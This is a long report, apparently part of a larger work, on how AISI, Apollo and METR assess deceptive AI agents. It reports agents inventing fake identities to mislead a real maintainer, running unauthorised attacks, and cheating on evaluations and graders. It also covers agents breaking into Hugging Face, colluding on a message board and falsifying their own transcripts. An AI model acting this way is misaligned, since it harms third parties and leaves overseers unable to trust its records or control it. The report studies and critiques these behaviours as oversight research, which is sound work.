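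The figures imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%) went out of bounds. These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere. The runs influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. One Mythos 5 agent also took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

AISI's set-up also contributed to the behaviour. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI did not think this fully explained what happened, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the information they needed. A week before the incident, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later admitted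 that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

AISI could not establish whether Mythos 5 understood that the maintainer was a real person. Its conduct was deceptive either way under this report's definition, because it invented the identities and intended the maintainer to believe in them. The answer matters more for predicting the model's behaviour in ordinary work, since an agent that took the maintainer for part of an exercise might behave better when it knew the person was real.

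Because the agents acted on public websites, some of the evidence originated outside AISI and the developers. AISI said that GitHub, the site hosting the project, confirmed violations of its terms of service, and the project's maintainer saw the malicious code and the messages supporting it. But AISI and GitHub then removed what the agent had left behind, so anyone checking the incident now depends more on AISI's transcripts and technical report. AISI said it planned to have METR review the incident, and Anthropic planned its own assessment of the transcripts. In October AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

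### Astra in a simulation

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time inside a simulation with no live targets. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unauthorised attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this activity in the released product, were off during the test.

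The 29.2% is the rate of completed attacks, not of deception. Astra used deception in some of those attacks. It created fake identities to mislead simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. To measure how often Astra deceived anyone, AISI would have to count the runs that contained deceptive acts, whether or not the attack succeeded.

Astra was more open with the people in charge of it, and often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This looks more like a convenient interpretation of the reply than concealment. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit Astra to named local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks outside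 them, so ambiguous instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour.

OpenAI could report that Astra attacked the bait in 0% of OpenAI's own hacking tests because those tests posed different temptations from the external ones. OpenAI had built its test after the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI also said that information from earlier incidents was valuable for assessing models. A test modelled on a known incident shows whether a model repeats it, but a model can pass one such test and fail another. AISI called detecting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem.

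### The criticism from AISI's own researchers

A year before these results, twelve AISI researchers had questioned the quality of the evidence for AI scheming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared it with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, noted down the most impressive signs and rarely asked how often such signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it.

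Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In a famous example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model posed as a blind person to persuade a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so readers cannot tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

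The paper also criticised studies for missing or weak comparisons. In one study of sandbagging, researchers told models to give wrong answers, and the models did, as would a model that was simply following instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted a surprising move as a possible attempt to confuse the opponent, although it might just have been a bad move. The chess study had stronger evidence for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

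Summerfield and colleagues also questioned the stories used in these tests. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals and treat its wavering between them as a sign of danger. Summerfield and colleagues suggested a harmless equivalent, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers there too, the original result seemed frightening because of the story. They made a similar complaint about Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a model could threaten to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's system card reported blackmail in 84% of runs even when the replacement shared the model's values, but Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only other option was to accept replacement.

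Last, they objected to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which attribute beliefs and desires to a model when simpler explanations have not been ruled out. They argued that to call something deception, a researcher should show that the model gave false information while keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

Summerfield and colleagues also considered how defenders of scheming research might reply. The most persuasive defence of anecdotes is that one clear case proves a behaviour possible, and developers who wait for statistics may act too late. They granted that early publication is sometimes right when models change every few months. But they compared a single transcript to one wrong "out" call by a tennis player, because observers need to see more points before they can tell cheating from a mistake.

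A defender could also say that the chain of thought shows the model planning to deceive. The authors accepted this as suggestive, but warned against reading such text literally. Another argument is that a capable model is dangerous whatever its tendencies. The authors replied that a capable model poses a smaller risk if it follows instructions, because people can tell it what to do.

Much of this criticism applies to Apollo's Opus 4 test, because its prompts encouraged the model to pursue a goal single-mindedly. The comparison with earlier models is more robust, because a leading prompt does not explain why one model responds to it so much more than another. The 2025 study with OpenAI had better controls. It measured the same models before and after training, then edited their reasoning to test a specific explanation.

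AISI's 2026 results weaken the claim that deception appears only when researchers script it. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive the maintainer, and AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Scientific American reported that AISI considered it the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions. But neither AISI test demonstrates scheming as Summerfield and colleagues define it, which requires a model to covertly pursue a misaligned goal. Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, by means AISI had not intended.

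The paper's distinction between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do) also helps in interpreting AISI's later work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI had instructed them to do so, so the result is evidence of their hacking ability, not of deception.

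### Limits that outside testing does not remove

Even when testers have the right version of a model, they may see too little of it. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it more widely as an internal agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later internal use, which Anthropic was monitoring. The long tasks that worried the company were hard to reproduce in such a short review. Outside testers with an early snapshot face a greater difficulty, because they may never see the final model or its everyday work.

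Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. In the study of o3 and o4-mini, models that thought they were being tested took fewer covert actions, so the measured rates may have been too low. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra test, where it could have made the result too high, because a model may attack more freely if it believes its targets are not real. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI judged only that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether to adjust the 29.2% up or down.

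Apollo and AISI also need developers' cooperation for future tests, and OpenAI renewed its partnership with Apollo after their joint study. Neither organisation appears to have softened its main findings in these cases. Apollo advised its client against deployment, and AISI published damaging results about models from two companies whose voluntary cooperation it relies on. But readers cannot tell from published criticism whether the testers left anything out, or which tests a developer declined to allow.

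Testers have little control over how prominently a developer presents their findings. The software security company Socket pointed out in a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra left out independent findings of simulated attacks and fake identities. OpenAI had included them in the much longer system card. AISI published its own post about the attacks on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release.

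## METR's reviews of non-public material from AI companies

Apollo and AISI mainly test models. METR tests them too, but it also reads companies' internal documents, asks the companies questions and compares what it learns with what they publish. It can therefore notice when a developer's public account differs from the developer's internal evidence, which testing the model alone could not reveal.

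METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for assessing risk, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free model access and usage. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Companies therefore cannot pressure METR by withholding fees, though they can still refuse it access to their models. METR lists all its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. The only models on the list that it evaluated without company involvement are from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download.

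METR also has to keep the companies' information confidential. In February, METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Information at the strictest level stays with a limited group inside METR, so the rest of its staff cannot see some of the evidence.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Most assessments of AI risk concern one model at the time of its release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the organisation instead examined how companies use AI internally. It asked whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which had four steps:

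1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also answered a questionnaire on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could ask for facts to appear without its name.
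4. METR wrote the public report, sent the companies a draft a week ahead as a courtesy, and published it on 19 May 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

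METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this affected the design of the pilot and some of its judgements. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader who commented on METR's post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

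METR's overall conclusions cover the four companies together. It names companies for some of the evidence, such as incidents they had already published, but it tried not to invite comparisons between them. Companies probably disclosed more on these terms than they would have under their own names, but the combined conclusions are less useful to readers who want to know about one company. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail against someone trying to disable or fool it. A customer choosing between two of the companies would want to know whose monitoring was weaker. Combining the findings also makes later checks harder, because outsiders do not know which company supplied which information. If a company publishes an incident that contradicts something it told METR, they may not notice.

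### What METR found about deception

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. Its findings on deception come mainly from the evidence on motive. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

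This resembles what AISI saw when Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer while pursuing its assigned task. The objections that Summerfield and colleagues raised also apply less here, because METR gave little weight to constructed demonstrations of misbehaviour.

METR backed the finding with a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. It scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). By June 2026 the catalogue contained 44 cases. Of these, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

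| Where the incidents came from | Number | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models the companies shared | 18 | The transcripts, which METR published |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic's description |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI's description |
| Companies in the pilot, anonymously | 2 | Only what METR passed on |

These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents deceive. METR classed more than 100 solutions in its own tests as cheating and, after a quick review, picked the 18 most interesting. It also drew on what companies had published in enough detail, so a developer that described its failures fully would appear more often than one that didn't. Anthropic's large share therefore doesn't mean that its models behave worse.

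METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score how serious each case was within broad tiers, although seven of the cases came from that model's own system card. The full report includes the scoring rules and the individual scores, so readers who distrust this arrangement can grade the cases themselves.

None of the agents in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, but the catalogue includes only cases that somebody noticed. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to report or catch. Companies privately disclosed only two of the cases to METR, while 18 came from tests METR ran itself, so access to the models added far more cases to the catalogue than voluntary disclosure did.

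### What a redaction statement assures

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a statement from METR that, except where noted, no company removed information important to the report's conclusions. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that the redacted material contains neither the main support for the findings nor a strong reason to reject them.

The statement depends on what METR considered important. The companies removed what METR called "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and METR did not think these removals serious enough to mention individually. If one of them was an account of a model lying to an engineer, it might not have changed METR's estimate of the risk of a rogue deployment, but a researcher studying deception would have wanted to read it.

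A redaction statement also cannot cover material the reviewer never received. If a company withholds a damaging log from METR, METR can still truthfully say that nothing important was redacted.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a reviewer's access can vary. For the first review, published in October 2025, METR read an unredacted risk report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. The next report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work it was given. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again received the unredacted text, which included five passages withheld from the public, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR discussed the redactions and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

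### A section with no redactions

In May METR published a review of another Anthropic text, the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The section contained no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

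Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other internal material, and METR could still draw on what it had learned from the sabotage review. METR found that the survey only weakly supported such a strong conclusion. Sixteen employees had estimated how likely it was that Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

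Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to the model's system card, five had at first given a different answer. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers could not have known. Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

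One answer out of sixteen is a small error, but outsiders could not have found it by running Opus 4.6. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured staff to change their answers, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought that the report did not establish this. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the original report to rely on. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

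The publication terms were less favourable to METR than those of the Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the entire review, but did neither. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if a vetoed review never appeared. The Frontier Risk Report pilot had no such protection against a silent exit.

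METR published two versions of the review. One covers the text as it stood in April, and METR wrote the other as if Anthropic had already made the corrections it was expected to make. The second version does not list the miscounted answer as a fault. METR recommended the first version to readers, who can compare the two to see what METR's questions changed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of deep access

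In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI supplied the final model, access to its raw chain of thought, and a version without the usual safeguards. METR also received updated answers to questions from its pilot questionnaire. It still could not reliably measure how capable the model was.

METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods the task forbade. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code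 that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

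Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the upper limit of the interval rises to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes produced an estimate far beyond the range that the tasks can measure. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

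More access would not have settled the matter. Raw reasoning can help a tester recognise cheating, but it does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, because the model never tried to. METR's usual rule may therefore underrate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, and overrate one whose cheating testers miss, since each undetected cheat counts as a success.

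METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work. It based this partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which the company had shared.

Sol's behaviour was in one respect easier to establish than its ability, because METR saw the model cheat in METR's own runs. R&D World reported that OpenAI's system card also acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results. OpenAI told METR of incidents that included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, but the evidence for those attempts is OpenAI's account.

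METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was so visible. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This inference is weaker for a model that is good at hiding, and METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection. Ten weeks later, GPT-6 Astra triggered fewer alerts and its reasoning was less informative, the kind of result METR had warned would be hard to interpret.

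OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said the two had informally agreed to limit OpenAI's review to confidential material, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR wrote in June that outsiders needed deep access to a company's internal systems to determine whether its models were learning to evade monitoring. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do this and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

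Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie. An evaluator with other business at stake has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR, which takes no fee.

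On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to its models. It also agreed to let METR publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had still been seeking strict editorial control over evaluators, according to Reuters' sources.

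According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If an evaluator publishes nothing, readers therefore need to know its tier before drawing any conclusion from that.

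OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo, METR and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. METR had already investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. The most detailed public terms are Apollo's, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
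| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not approved in advance |
| Permitted redactions | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
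| Reply to redactions | METR can describe them and dispute them in public | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim is especially relevant to Astra because OpenAI doubts that it could catch covert sandbagging by the model.

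The rule on conversations could make the third claim hard to test. According to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer described seeing an internal model write a cover story. But Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

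Of the other three organisations, METR will run separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

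Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but readers can check the footnote themselves.

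OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Thezvi also thought the terms fell short of the promise, but welcomed the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners.

By the end of November, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, and OpenAI had signed one with Apollo. Anthropic's agreement came closer to the access promised in September. Since its placement began, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it labelled both "external review", as it had its earlier reviews. Apollo has promised two public reports on OpenAI. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027.

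## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the attack, three months before it announced its embedded assessments. It gave them more than a thousand transcripts with raw chains of thought, which outsiders rarely see. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

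### How the attack came to light

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the episode to May. Agents in training got their software from an internal store, and many had no direct access to the internet. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May some had used what they learned from the notes to get onto the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the store as a message board.

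A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Incident-response leaders did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

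In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards. On 8 July agents set up a message board in the new store. Two days later one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

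Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, did not know which model powered the system, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

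OpenAI made the connection only after a separate alert on 19 July about activity on its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said it had found the network name of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

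This match is strong corroboration because Hugging Face had collected its evidence before it knew whose agents were responsible. Readers therefore do not have to rely on OpenAI to know that the attack happened. But Hugging Face's records could not show what the agents were trying to achieve or whether they knew they were breaking the rules, because that evidence was on OpenAI's servers.

### The terms of the investigation

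OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

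METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had concealed anything or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

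The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

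OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. At that stage it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR checked how complete this selection was by taking 15 messages about the attack and looking in the selection for the agents that wrote them. It found only three. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

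For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of these transcripts. It took 100 random messages and traced 99 to agents in the combined set. The investigators first learned on this visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in their transcripts. If the work had ended after two days, the public report would have lacked this finding, even though nobody at OpenAI had tried to hide it.

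OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. The redaction statement says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". One of the noted redactions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, so the statement gives no assurance about that passage, which could help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

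OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions. It said it stood by its substantive conclusions.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

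The cheating began with tasks that could not be solved by the required route. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into that way. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and worked out how to generate the flag for any task. This took them less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

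The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. They spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It based this on an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour:

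| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Share for which it was the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | About 60% |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 | About 30% |

METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and it found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. There is good evidence that most of the agents had both motives, but weaker evidence about which mattered more.

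The agents planned to get scoring software to accept a cheat as a genuine success, which fits the definition of deception used here. They also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI. METR found very few attempts to deceive people. In one of the clearest, an agent with stolen credentials proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. In another case, an agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and consulted the board first. A second agent, which METR thought had probably taken part in the attack, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

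The raw reasoning also shows that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One noted "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Hugging Face's logs would have looked much the same if the agents had misunderstood their instructions, so investigators needed the raw reasoning to tell a knowing violation from a mistake.

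### When agents falsify their own records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, the agents made false entries that misrepresent what they ran or what the system returned. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

The 7% figure is probably too low, because METR later came across false entries that its automated search had missed. METR estimated that many more agents were interested in tampering, at least 20% by a strict standard and around half by looser ones.

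A log entry that supports a model's claim to have run a safety test is much weaker evidence if the model could have written the entry itself. Investigators of agents like these have to ask who could alter a record as well as what it contains.

METR had several reasons to trust most of what it read. Agents could not falsify an entry without first taking steps that remained visible in the transcript. They also discussed their tampering openly in their reasoning, and METR found no sign that they had manipulated the reasoning to fool the scorer. METR was unsure why, but one possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that nobody grades their reasoning. Future investigators may not have this advantage, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after the report, and its reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

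The location of a log also matters. Agents often edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not affect METR's transcripts, which came from a different system. Some agents realised this and edited the files anyway, in case it helped.

METR's copy of the message board was less reliable. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, so the agents could probably have deleted or changed messages first. METR thought tampering was unlikely because it had seen no successful deletions and the agents had little reason to tamper. But it had no transcripts from the later break-in and could not rule it out.

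METR argued against the possibility that some agents had falsified their records so well that nobody noticed. It reasoned that the gap between crude tests and perfect concealment is large, so investigators would expect to find some cases in between, and it found none. The agents' habit of sharing methods on the board supports this argument, because they would probably have posted messages about a successful technique. However, METR had not searched the board thoroughly for such messages.

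Many transcripts had gaps simply because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and wiped recent activity. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When it tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The order of the main events is therefore fairly reliable, but the order of two actions near the start or end of a transcript may be wrong.

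### Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what it found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

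Sol made ordinary mistakes. For example, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors.

The first AI analyst also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Its summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's repository did not make clear that the agent's conduct was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR did not think either analyst was lying.

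But METR could not rule out that Sol had lied elsewhere. Sol had cooperated with other agents on forbidden activity during the incident, and METR worried that reading about this cooperation might make Sol more inclined to protect those agents. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident it would have caught any.

This affects some findings more than others. A sceptic with access to the data could open any of the 96 falsified transcripts and look at the false entry. The count of messages on the board comes from text-pattern searches that someone else could rerun. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much less secure, because Sol may have overlooked cases and the investigators mostly read what Sol had picked out. Sol's known bias would also make deception look rarer. OpenAI's own monitoring had found nothing notable either, but those scans were still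 unfinished when its researchers described them to METR.

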